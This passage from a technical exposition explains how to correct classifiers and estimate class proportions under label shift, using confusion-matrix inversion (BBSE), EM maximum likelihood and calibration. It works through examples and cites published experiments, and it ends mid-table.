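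The threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses $20, while approving costs the full amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% if it isn't. The bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the probability of fraud is above 3.8%, and a $100 purchase only if it is above 15.5%. Suppose a classifier trained on half fraudulent and half legitimate payments gives a purchase a score of 0.9, and 1% of real payments are fraudulent. The corrected probability is 8.3%, so the bank should refuse the purchase if it is for $1,000 and approve it if it is for $100, whereas with the uncorrected score it would refuse in both cases.

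Flores and colleagues account for both the shift and the costs in one estimate of performance. They weight each labelled source example in proportion to w(y), and weight correct negatives according to the relative costs. A hospital can use this estimate to predict how well the corrected classifier will perform on the target population before it has any target labels.

Users who care about macro-F1 or about finding rare classes usually have no explicit costs, and they need a different threshold again. With a balanced source and 10% positives in the target, the options are:

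| What the user maximises | Threshold on the corrected probability | Cut-off on x | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Recall averaged over classes | 0.10 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

*Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) explains that the best rule for average recall is to divide each posterior by the proportion of its class and pick the class with the largest result. This is equivalent to correcting for a target in which all classes are equally common, so a user who wants to maximize average recall doesn't need to know q(y).

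Macro-F1 has no such formula, because the best threshold depends on the class proportions and on how much the classes overlap. With two classes, one can try many thresholds on labelled source examples weighted by w(y) and keep the best. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes a cruder method, used in a snake-identification contest scored on macro-F1. It subtracts a tuned multiple of log p(y) from each class score. The training set had 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest.

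### The minimax rule

Someone who doesn't know the target proportions, and doesn't trust an estimate of them, can instead choose the rule whose worst error rate over all possible proportions is as low as possible. This is the minimax rule. The error rate of a fixed classifier is

error = q(pos) (1 − R) + q(neg) F

As q(pos) goes from 0 to 1, the error rate changes linearly from F to 1 − R, so the worst case is the larger of the two. Raising the cut-off lowers F and raises 1 − R, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal. In the two-Gaussian example, they are equal at a cut-off of 0, where both are 0.16, so the error rate is 0.16 at every prevalence.

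Saerens and colleagues also describe this rule as the most accurate one for the least favourable class proportions, meaning those for which the best classifier makes the most errors. In the example these are 50% and 50%. *DRoP* (2024) shows that this depends on the two classes being equally spread out. If one class has twice the standard deviation of the other and the class means are far enough apart, the least favourable proportions are two thirds for the more variable class and one third for the other. With many classes, the problem has no simple solution. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) breaks it into two steps, finding the best classifier for given proportions and then the worst proportions for that classifier.

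The minimax rule is less accurate than the best achievable rule when the real class proportions are not the least favourable ones. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes this geometrically. The lowest achievable error, plotted against the class proportion, is a curve that bulges upward. The error of any fixed rule that is optimal at some proportion is a straight line touching the curve at that point. The minimax rule's line is horizontal and touches the curve at its peak, so the gap between them widens as the proportion moves away from the peak in either direction. The minimax rule's error rate is 0.16 at every proportion. The lowest achievable error rate is also 0.16 with 50% positives, but it is 0.07 with 10% and less than 0.01 with 1%.

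Even rough knowledge of the class proportions greatly reduces the extra error that comes from guarding against the worst case. If the clinic knows only that between 1% and 20% of patients are ill, the worst case is 20%, so the minimax rule is the best rule for 20%, with a cut-off of 0.69. Its error rate is at most 0.11 within that range, and about 0.05 if the true share is 1%. I expect a clinic with a decent survey would have little reason to use the unrestricted minimax rule.

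### When the correction makes things worse

The derivation assumes label shift when it sets p(x|y) equal to q(x|y), and knowing the true target proportions does not remove the need for this assumption. In the town with the dusty mine, hiring raised the share of ill people from 10% to 17%, while each miner's risk stayed at 0.31. A clinic that applied the formula with the correct new share would incorrectly raise a miner's probability to 0.45.

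Careless sampling can break the condition too. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its controls from the general population. Besides having the disease, the patients differ from the controls in having sought care and had the right tests, and changing the intercept can't correct for that. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the condition is hard to meet for rare classes, because a few training examples seldom represent the class as it will appear in use.

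The derivation also requires the classifier's outputs to be calibrated, that is, to equal the true source posteriors. Suppose the developers of the two-Gaussian classifier work in a clinic where 10% of patients are positive, but balance the training set by repeating the positive examples. This multiplies the odds by 9, so the classifier gives a score of 0.5 at x = 0, where only 10% of the clinic's patients are positive. The target has 50% positives, so these scores are already correct for it, and accuracy is 0.84. If the developers then compute w(y) from the clinic's 10%, they multiply the odds by 9 again. The cut-off drops to −1.10, the classifier flags 54% of the negatives, and accuracy falls to 0.72.

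The remedy here is to set p(y) to the proportions that the scores reflect, 50%. Those proportions are not always obvious. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the proportions a network has effectively learned can differ from the class frequencies in its training data, and estimates them from the network's predictions. Sipka and colleagues tested corrections based on class frequencies and on predictions, using a network trained on data where 100 classes were unequally common and applied to data where they were equally common. After a standard calibration step, correcting with the training class frequencies lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 30.4%, and correcting with the network's average predictions raised it to 34.5%.

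Inaccurate probabilities also limit the correction when it helps. Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on 50 cases from each class of three medical datasets and tested them where 20% of cases were in the first class. Correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. The first two gains are large, but assigning every case to the more common class would have given 80% accuracy. With accurate probabilities, the corrected classifier would have done at least that well, apart from sampling noise.

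Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at one threshold needs calibrated scores only at that threshold. But the correction moves the threshold, from 0.5 to 0.1 in the running example, so a classifier whose developers checked it only around 0.5 may be poorly calibrated around 0.1, where the decision is now made.

With two classes, developers can avoid relying on calibrated probabilities by choosing the threshold directly on labelled source examples weighted by w(y), which uses only the ranking of the scores. Elkan recommends setting thresholds empirically for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, because its probabilities tend to be too extreme but its ranking tends to be right. With more than two classes, there is no single threshold to search for, so the probabilities have to be calibrated.

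## Estimating the target class proportions from the classifier's known errors

The posterior correction needs the target's class proportions, and a clinic without a local survey has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs. The share of patients that the classifier flags, an estimate known as classify and count, can be far from the true proportion. In the two-Gaussian example, the classifier built for the population with 10% positives flags only 23.9% of a target in which 50% are positive. Its developers can measure how often it errs on each class, and under label shift those error rates also hold in the target, so the clinic can use them to work back from the flagged share to the true one.

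### The confusion-matrix identity

Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. Under label shift the members of a class receive each prediction as often in the target as in the source, for the same reason that recall stays the same:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

To get the overall frequency of a prediction in the target, multiply by the share of each class and add up:

q(ŷ) = sum over all classes y of p(ŷ|y) q(y)

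Since q(y) = w(y) p(y), and p(ŷ|y) p(y) is the joint frequency p(ŷ, y), this is the same as

q(ŷ) = sum over all classes y of p(ŷ, y) w(y)

There is one equation for each predicted class and one unknown weight for each true class. In matrix notation the equations are μ = Cw, where C is the source confusion matrix, with entries p(ŷ, y), and μ lists the target's predicted-class frequencies. The solution is w = C⁻¹μ. Developers estimate C on labelled source examples held out of training, because a classifier usually makes fewer errors on its own training examples. To get μ, they run the classifier on the target inputs and count its predictions.

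The classifier in the running example has a recall of 0.461 and a false-positive rate of 0.018, so

0.461 q(pos) + 0.018 (1 − q(pos)) = 0.239

q(pos) = (0.239 − 0.018) / (0.461 − 0.018) = 0.50

The version with weights gives the same answer:

0.0461 w(pos) + 0.0161 w(neg) = 0.239

0.0539 w(pos) + 0.8839 w(neg) = 0.761

Its solution is w(pos) = 5 and w(neg) = 0.56, which are the weights that the posterior correction needs.

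The same reasoning applies to the pneumonia model of Lipton and colleagues, which flags 5% of the January patients. It flagged about 0.1% of patients in August, so its false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%, and nearly all the January flags are correct. If the model finds half of the pneumonia cases, about 10% of the January patients have pneumonia.

### Negative proportions and how to repair them

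The formula can return an impossible proportion. If the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the estimate is negative, and if it is above the recall, the estimate exceeds 1. Under label shift, neither can happen with unlimited data, but both can happen in small samples. If 2% of the target is positive, the classifier in the running example flags 2.7% of cases on average, but in about a quarter of samples of 100 cases it flags one case or none. One flag gives an estimate of (0.01 − 0.018)/0.443, or −1.8%.

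A small labelled sample can cause the same problem. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct a survey of HIV in pregnancy in which 12 of 225 people (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave 1 false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. One more false positive in the validation study would have made the corrected prevalence about −1%.

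A negative weight makes the posterior correction output negative probabilities. The effect is worse in retraining, because the training algorithm then tries to increase the loss on that class, and the loss has no upper limit. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, and earlier authors likewise clipped proportions to between 0 and 1. With more than two classes, the clipped proportions no longer add up to one, so they need rescaling.

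Vucetic and Obradovic used another method in *Classification on Data with Biased Class Distribution* (2001). They randomly resample the labelled and unlabelled data many times, solve the equations each time, discard the impossible solutions and average the rest. With five classes and 250 examples in each sample, they had to discard more than three quarters of the solutions. The average is always above zero for every class, so the method overstates the proportion of any class that is absent from the target.

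A constrained fit looks only at possible proportions and picks those that best explain the observed predictions. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, minimise the sum of squared differences between the two sides of the equations. They cite Bunse, in *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count*, for evidence that this is a sensible default. Sipka and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the predictions instead. If n(ŷ) is the number of target inputs with prediction ŷ, they choose the proportions that maximise

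sum over ŷ of n(ŷ) log [sum over y of p(ŷ|y) q(y)]

With two classes, clipping and both constrained fits give the same answer, 0 or 1, whenever the direct solution gives an impossible proportion, but with three classes they can differ. Suppose a classifier labels every healthy person correctly but mistakes 40% of flu cases for hay fever and 40% of hay fever cases for flu. In a sample of 100 patients, it predicts flu for 35, hay fever for 15 and no illness for 50.

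| Method | Flu | Hay fever | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 75% | −25% | 50% |
| Clipping and rescaling | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Constrained least squares | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Constrained likelihood | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The classifier never makes mistakes about healthy people, so half the sample must be healthy. Clipping and rescaling loses this information, but the constrained fits keep it, at least approximately.

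Sipka and colleagues used three image collections, with 100, 365 and 1,000 classes, to measure how much the repair matters. They trained classifiers on data in which some classes were much rarer than others and tested them on data in which all classes were equally common. They then applied the posterior correction with the class proportions estimated by each method.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
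|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.7 | 25.1 | 34.3 |
| Direct solution | 21.4 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| Constrained likelihood | 33.0 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| True proportions | 34.1 | 33.0 | 37.3 |

The direct solution did much worse than the uncorrected classifier. The constrained fit helped on two datasets and did slightly worse on the third. With balanced training data and unbalanced test data, the direct solution was almost as good as the constrained fit (68.06% against 68.08% on CIFAR-100). The direct solution probably did badly in the first comparison because a classifier trained on very few examples of a class hardly ever predicts it, which makes the equations nearly unsolvable.

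### From screening tests to black-box predictors

Damke and Hüllermeier trace the two-class formula back at least to 1966, when Gart and Buck compared a screening test with a reference test. Epidemiologists now name the formula after Rogan and Gladen, who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. McLachlan's 1992 textbook on discriminant analysis gives the matrix version for any number of classes.

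Vucetic and Obradovic combined the estimate with the posterior correction. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with three equally common classes and applied them to data in which the classes made up 75%, 17% and 8% of cases. With 500 labelled test examples and 500 unlabelled inputs, their average estimates were 75%, 17% and 9%, and the correction raised accuracy from 80.0% to 87.4%. When the class proportions had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

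In a series of papers from 2005, George Forman named the task quantification and the method adjusted count. Forman also noticed that the best threshold for decisions may not be the best for estimation, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. In the running example, that difference is 0.443 at the classifier's threshold of 1.10 and 0.683 at a threshold of 0. According to *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), Forman's remedy is to compute the estimate at every threshold where the difference exceeds 0.25 and take the median.

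Lipton and colleagues published the formula above in 2018 as black-box shift estimation (BBSE), and learned of the epidemiological work only after submitting their paper. They showed that the formula suits modern machine learning, where an input may be an image with thousands of pixels, because the equations involve only the predictions. The predictor can be any program, even a biased or uncalibrated one, provided its confusion matrix is invertible. They used the weights for retraining and based a test for label shift on the same identity. They also proved that the estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true weights as both samples grow, and bounded its error for finite samples.

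### The error bound

With high probability, the squared error of the estimated weights, summed over the classes, is at most

(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled source examples used to estimate the confusion matrix, m is the number of target inputs, k is the number of classes, and c is a constant.

The term with n covers errors in the confusion matrix. The equations multiply those errors by the weights, so the term grows with ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, which measures the size of the shift. In the running example ‖w‖² is 25.3, but it would be 2 if the proportions had not changed. The term with m covers errors in the target's predicted-class frequencies. More target inputs reduce this term but not the term with n.

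The factor σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is the length of the shortest result from multiplying the matrix by a list of k numbers whose squares add up to one. When σ is small, very different weights can produce almost the same predicted-class frequencies, so solving the equations magnifies small errors. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest class, which is 0.1 in the running example, while the actual classifier has a σ of 0.045. If its developers had trained and tested it on a balanced source, σ would be 0.34 and 1/σ² would be more than 50 times smaller. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose the labelled examples but knows nothing about the target to collect equal numbers from each class.

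The bound is useful for identifying what matters, but it is too loose to serve as a margin of error. It requires n to exceed 80 log n/σ², which in the running example means more than half a million labelled cases. With two classes, Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce, gives a practical answer:

variance = [q(ŷ=pos) q(ŷ=neg)/m + q(pos)² R(1 − R)/n(pos) + q(neg)² F(1 − F)/n(neg)] / (R − F)²

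Here n(pos) and n(neg) are the numbers of labelled positives and negatives. With 1,000 labelled cases, 100 of them positive, and 1,000 target inputs, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Unlimited target inputs would lower that only to 5.7, because most of the error comes from measuring recall on 100 positives. With a classifier from a balanced source and 500 labelled cases from each class, the standard error would be 2.9.

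### Classes that the classifier cannot tell apart

If a classifier predicts flu for half of the flu cases and half of the hay fever cases, and hay fever for the rest, it will predict flu half the time whether everyone in the target population has flu or everyone has hay fever. The two columns of the confusion matrix are proportional, so σ is zero and the equations have infinitely many solutions. A constrained fit will still return an answer, but its split between the two classes is arbitrary.

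A classifier that separates the classes only slightly is nearly as bad. If its recall is 0.25 and its false-positive rate is 0.20, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share of examples flagged changes the estimated proportion of positives by 20 points. In the running example, the same error changes it by 2.3 points.

A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can estimate prevalence. A classifier that flags nobody can be very accurate when positives are rare, but its predictions contain no information about prevalence. One that is always wrong would give perfect estimates, and Edwards and colleagues confirm that the formula works for tests that do worse than chance. Lipton and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor with the largest σ, which requires labels only from the source. If σ is below a chosen minimum, their algorithm sets every weight to one, which leaves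 the classifier uncorrected. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses, such as flu and hay fever. Developers then know the combined share of the two, which may be all they need.

### Hard and soft predictions

The method so far uses only the class the classifier chooses, called a hard prediction. The identity also holds for soft predictions, which are the class probabilities themselves, because the average of any function of x within a class stays the same under label shift. Each column of the soft confusion matrix contains the average probabilities for one class's source examples, and the average probabilities on the target replace the counts of predicted classes. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) calls this method probabilistic adjusted count.

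| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Average over positives | 0.461 | 0.470 |
| Average over negatives | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| Average over the target | 0.239 | 0.265 |
| Estimated share of positives | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error (1,000 labelled, 1,000 unlabelled) | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |

The soft version is more precise in the running example because it distinguishes a score of 0.45 from a score of 0.01. It can also work for a class that the classifier never ranks first. Such a class has an empty row in the hard confusion matrix, but its members may still get higher scores for it than other cases do.

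The soft version is valid even if the scores are uncalibrated, because the same distortion affects the source and target averages. The scores must still be informative, and Damke and Hüllermeier say that whether soft predictions help depends on the problem. Sipka and colleagues usually got better results with the soft version. On CIFAR-100 with a training set of unequal classes, it raised accuracy after correction with the direct solution from 21.4% to 26.6%. The uncorrected classifier reached 31.7%, so the constrained fit is still needed with soft predictions.

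### Experiments with BBSE

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. They simulated label shift by resampling images class by class, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold. For MNIST, they trained a small neural network on half of the training data and computed the confusion matrix on the other half. The source classes were equally common. They drew the target's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. At α = 0.1, a typical draw gives one class more than 40% of the cases and leaves several with almost none. They repeated the experiment 20 times at each of three values of α.

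The comparison method was kernel mean matching, which compares whole inputs instead of predictions. Its error fell more slowly than BBSE's as the data grew, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so it could handle at most 8,000. BBSE did worse than the baseline on extremely small datasets because it uses half of the labelled examples for the confusion matrix.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the share of each of the ten classes in turn, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They also tried Dirichlet shifts with α from 1,000 down to 0.001. In both cases they compared a network retrained with the estimated weights to an ordinary one, and report that the weights improved predictions.

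Sipka and colleagues later applied BBSE's weights to the predicted probabilities without retraining the classifier. When the training data were balanced and the test data were not, accuracy rose to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and 80.7% on Places365. These gains were about three quarters of those from using the true proportions. When the training data were imbalanced and the test data were balanced, BBSE slightly reduced accuracy on both datasets and lowered it from 34.3% to 30.8% on ImageNet. They also varied the number of target inputs and concluded that it is better not to estimate the proportions when there are extremely few.

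### BBSE as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use BBSE as a baseline. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) ranks it above the kernel methods and below its successor RLLS, which shrinks the estimated weights. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* lists a generalised form of probabilistic adjusted count among the methods that perform well with many classes.

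Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, examined what happens when users treat the estimated weights as exact. They built prediction sets meant to contain the true class 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, sets based on BBSE's estimate contained it noticeably less often than that. The same happened on a collection of news articles under extreme shifts.

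Their alternative starts with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted-class frequency. It keeps every list of non-negative weights that satisfies the equations for some values inside those intervals, then reports the smallest and largest weight for each class. Because it never inverts the matrix, its intervals are no wider than those of an earlier method that solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the new intervals were nearly 2,000 times narrower on average.

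BBSE does badly when something other than the class proportions has changed. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) applied BBSE to classifiers given images from a new scanner. The correction lowered macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average. The new scanner changed how the images in each class looked, so the old confusion matrix no longer described the classifier's errors, and the estimated proportions were unreliable.

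Label shift held in the experiments in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and 2,500 labelled validation images, classify and count had a mean squared error of 0.050 in the weights, while RLLS had an error of 0.004 with hard predictions and 0.005 with soft ones. Both versions of RLLS did better than maximum likelihood when the classifier's scores were uncalibrated, but worse after suitable calibration.

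## Estimating the target class proportions by maximum likelihood, and why calibration decides the result

BBSE summarizes the target data by the number of inputs predicted in each class or by the average scores. Maximum likelihood instead uses each input's scores separately and chooses the class proportions that make the observed target inputs most probable. Its estimates are usually more precise than BBSE's, but only if the classifier's scores are calibrated.

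### The likelihood and the EM algorithm

Suppose the target sample has m inputs. If the class proportions are q(y), the probability of seeing these inputs is

L = product over inputs i of [sum over classes y of p(x_i|y) q(y)]

Label shift allows the source's p(x|y) to appear here. Nobody knows p(x|y) for something as complicated as an X-ray, but Bayes' rule turns it into p(y|x) p(x)/p(y), and p(x) does not depend on the proportions we are looking for. Maximising L is therefore the same as maximising

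sum over i of log [sum over y of w(y) p(y|x_i)]

This needs only the classifier's scores and the source proportions. The inner sum is q(x)/p(x), the total that the posterior correction divides by.

No formula gives the maximum directly. Saerens and colleagues find it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimation when part of the data is missing. Here the labels are missing. The algorithm starts from the source proportions and repeats two steps:

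1. Correct every score with the posterior correction, using the current proportions.
2. Average the corrected scores over the target inputs. The averages are the new proportions.

If we knew the labels, we would estimate the proportions by counting. Since we don't, we average the corrected scores, which are the expected counts under the current guess of the proportions.

In the running example, the source has 10% positives, and the six target patients have x = −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. These values are symmetric around zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the share of positives in the target is exactly 50%.

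| x | Source score | Corrected for 27% | Corrected for 39% | Corrected for 45% | Corrected for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| −1 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| −0.5 | 0.039 | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.497 | 0.636 | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
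| Average | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The average of each column is the estimated share of positives, which the next column corrects for. The estimate rises from 10% to 27%, 39%, 45% and 48%, and the remaining gap to 50% roughly halves each time. The six inputs are 4.5 times as probable if 50% of patients are positive as they are if 10% are. The classifier flags only one of the six patients, so BBSE would estimate 34%.

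EM estimates each class proportion as an average of probabilities, so it never gives the negative proportions that the direct solution of BBSE can give. It must start with a positive share for every class, because a class that starts at zero stays at zero.

### The first experiments

Saerens and colleagues tested the EM algorithm on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with 20 features and two classes, each drawn from its own normal distribution. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each class and applied it to nine test sets of 1,000 cases, in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. They repeated this ten times. EM never took more than five iterations.

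| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Corrected with EM | Corrected with confusion matrix | Corrected with true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

EM's estimates were closer to the truth than the confusion matrix's at all nine shares, but EM improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The comparison somewhat favored EM, because Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training cases, where a network makes fewer errors than on new ones.

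They then made the network worse by cutting its training set from 1,000 cases to 100, and tested it with 20% of cases in the first class. The average gap between the network's scores and the true posteriors grew from about 0.1 to about 0.2. Over all conditions, EM overestimated the first class's share by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the confusion matrix method. On their three medical datasets, where the true share was also 20%, EM estimated 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. For diabetes, correcting the classifier with EM's estimate raised accuracy to 76.3%, two points less than correcting it with the true share.

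In almost every Ringnorm test, both methods gave estimates that were too close to 50%, the class proportion in the training set. Saerens and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the network, and a calculation below shows how overconfident scores would produce the same error.

### Why there is only one peak to find

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a set of proportions better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this can't happen. In the log-likelihood, the sum inside each logarithm is a linear function of the proportions. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so the log-likelihood is concave. The permitted proportions, which are non-negative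 and add up to one, form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Every local maximum of a concave function on a convex set is a global maximum, so EM reaches the global maximum, as does any standard optimiser for such problems.

However, more than one set of proportions can maximize the likelihood. If two classes always receive scores in the same ratio, the likelihood is the same however we divide their combined share between them. The BBSE equations also have infinitely many solutions in this case. The guarantee also applies only to the likelihood computed from the scores, so if the scores are wrong, EM maximizes the wrong likelihood.

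### What overconfident scores do to the estimate

Modern neural networks often produce scores that are too extreme. A network may give a score of 0.99 to a group of cases when only 90% of them belong to the predicted class. Garg and colleagues use an example with two Gaussians to show exactly how this affects maximum likelihood.

The classes are those of the running example, but with equal numbers of each in the source. A crude classifier gives a probability c of being positive when x ≥ 0, and 1 − c otherwise. On the source, 84.1% of the cases with x ≥ 0 are positive, so the classifier is calibrated if c = 0.841. If only 10% of the target is positive, the share of target cases with x ≥ 0 is 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.9 × 0.159 = 22.7%.

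The likelihood treats c as the true recall. The maximum is at the share q(pos) for which the expected frequency of high scores equals the observed one:

c q(pos) + (1 − c) (1 − q(pos)) = 0.227

This is the confusion-matrix equation with c in place of the measured error rates. Its solution depends heavily on c:

| Score c | Estimated share of positives |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (underconfident) | 4.5% |
| 0.841 (calibrated) | 10.0% |
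| 0.95 (overconfident) | 19.7% |
| 0.99 (very overconfident) | 22.1% |

As c approaches 1, the estimate approaches 22.7%, the share of cases flagged, so maximum likelihood with a fully overconfident classifier gives the same estimate as classify and count. BBSE would return 10% for every c above 0.5, because it uses error rates measured on labelled data and not the values of the scores.

If α is the true share of positives, the error in the estimate is

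(1 − 2α) (0.841 − c) / (1 − 2c)

Garg and colleagues' formula is four times this one because they add the errors in the two weights, and each weight is twice the corresponding proportion. The first factor measures the size of the shift and the second measures the miscalibration. Without a shift, the error is zero however badly calibrated the scores are, so a developer who tests the method on unshifted data could miss the problem. Collecting more target inputs doesn't reduce the error, because m does not appear in the formula.

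### Temperature, bias and the source proportions

Developers can recalibrate a network without retraining it, using labelled source examples that they held out of training. Let z(y) be the network's raw score for class y, before exponentiating and rescaling. The main methods differ in how they adjust the raw scores:

| Method | Adjusted score | Parameters for k classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z(y)/T | 1 |
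| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | z(y)/T + b(y) | k + 1 |
| Vector scaling | W(y) z(y) + b(y) | 2k |

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the parameters that minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the true class, on the held-out examples. Alexandari and colleagues introduced the bias-corrected version after noticing that temperature scaling gave some classes too much probability on average and others too little.

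A temperature can't remove such errors because it is the same for every class. Suppose that in the running example the network has learned log odds of 4x − 2.20, while the true ones are 2x − 2.20. A temperature of 2 corrects the slope but gives 2x − 1.10, which raises the score at x = 0 from the correct 0.10 to 0.25. Adding a bias of −1.10 restores the correct score.

The EM algorithm also needs the source proportions p(y). As with the posterior correction, the class frequencies in the labelled data may be the wrong choice. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, if the target has the same distribution as the source, EM returns its starting proportions if and only if they equal the classifier's average predictions on the source. Suppose 10% of the source is positive but the classifier's scores average 15%. If EM starts at 10%, its first step moves the estimate to 15% although the distribution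 hasn't changed, and later steps build on that error. Alexandari and colleagues therefore set p(y) to the average calibrated prediction on the held-out examples.

EM's source proportions can be set to the label frequencies or to the classifier's average predictions on held-out examples, and how much the choice matters depends on the calibration. Alexandari and colleagues tried both with a network that grades diabetic eye damage (retinopathy) from 0 (healthy) to 4 using photographs of the back of the eye. After temperature scaling, using label frequencies cut accuracy by about 65 percentage points in a target with 50% healthy eyes and by about 92 points in one with 90%, where nearly every prediction was then wrong. Using average predictions raised accuracy by about 2 points in both. After bias correction, the choice made no difference, because fitting the biases forces the average predictions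 to match the label frequencies on the held-out examples.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* seems to contradict the rule of Alexandari and colleagues. On handwritten digits with an uncalibrated network and 500 validation images, using label frequencies instead of average predictions cut EM's squared weight error under strong shift from 0.0139 to 0.0006. But the comparison appears to concern the last step, which divides the estimated target proportions by the source proportions to get the weights. The rule protects the iterations before that step, so both findings can hold. A developer who uses a calibration method with class biases does not have to choose between the two kinds of source proportions.

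### The comparison on images

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with BBSE and its regularised successor RLLS on CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks, held back 10,000 training images for calibration and the confusion matrix, and drew the target proportions from Dirichlet distributions, with ten trials per network. The table gives the median squared error in the weights, averaged over classes, for the strongest shift (α = 0.1) with 8,000 validation images and 8,000 target images.

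| Calibration | Calibration error of the predicted class | Weight error, EM | Weight error, soft BBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.0% | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.9% | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Vector scaling | 1.0% | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

Calibration with bias correction reduced EM's typical error per weight from about 0.09 to 0.014, but barely changed BBSE's, which stayed at about 0.03.

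Developers could overlook the problem if they relied on the expected calibration error, shown in the second column. This measure sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class and compares that probability with the accuracy in each bin. Temperature scaling removes most of this error but hardly improves EM, because the measure ignores the probabilities of the other nine classes, whereas EM averages all ten. Alexandari and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood, which also depends on class biases, better indicated how much a calibration method would help.

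Under mild shift (α = 10), all the methods performed about equally well, with errors around 0.0005. This fits the Gaussian formula, in which the damage from miscalibration grows with the shift. Better weights also improved accuracy less than one might expect. At α = 0.1, correcting with EM raised accuracy by 5.3 points without calibration and by 5.8 points with bias correction, although bias correction made the weight error 36 times smaller. When one class dominates the target, even rough weights shift most uncertain predictions towards it.

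For the retinopathy data, 73% of eyes in the source were healthy, and the researchers resampled the test images so that 50% or 90% were. With 1,500 calibration images, the results depended on the direction of the shift:

| Healthy eyes in the target | Calibration | Weight error, EM | Weight error, soft BBSE | Accuracy gain from EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.197 | 0.434 | 2.2 points |
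| 50% | Bias-corrected | 0.195 | 0.464 | 4.6 points |
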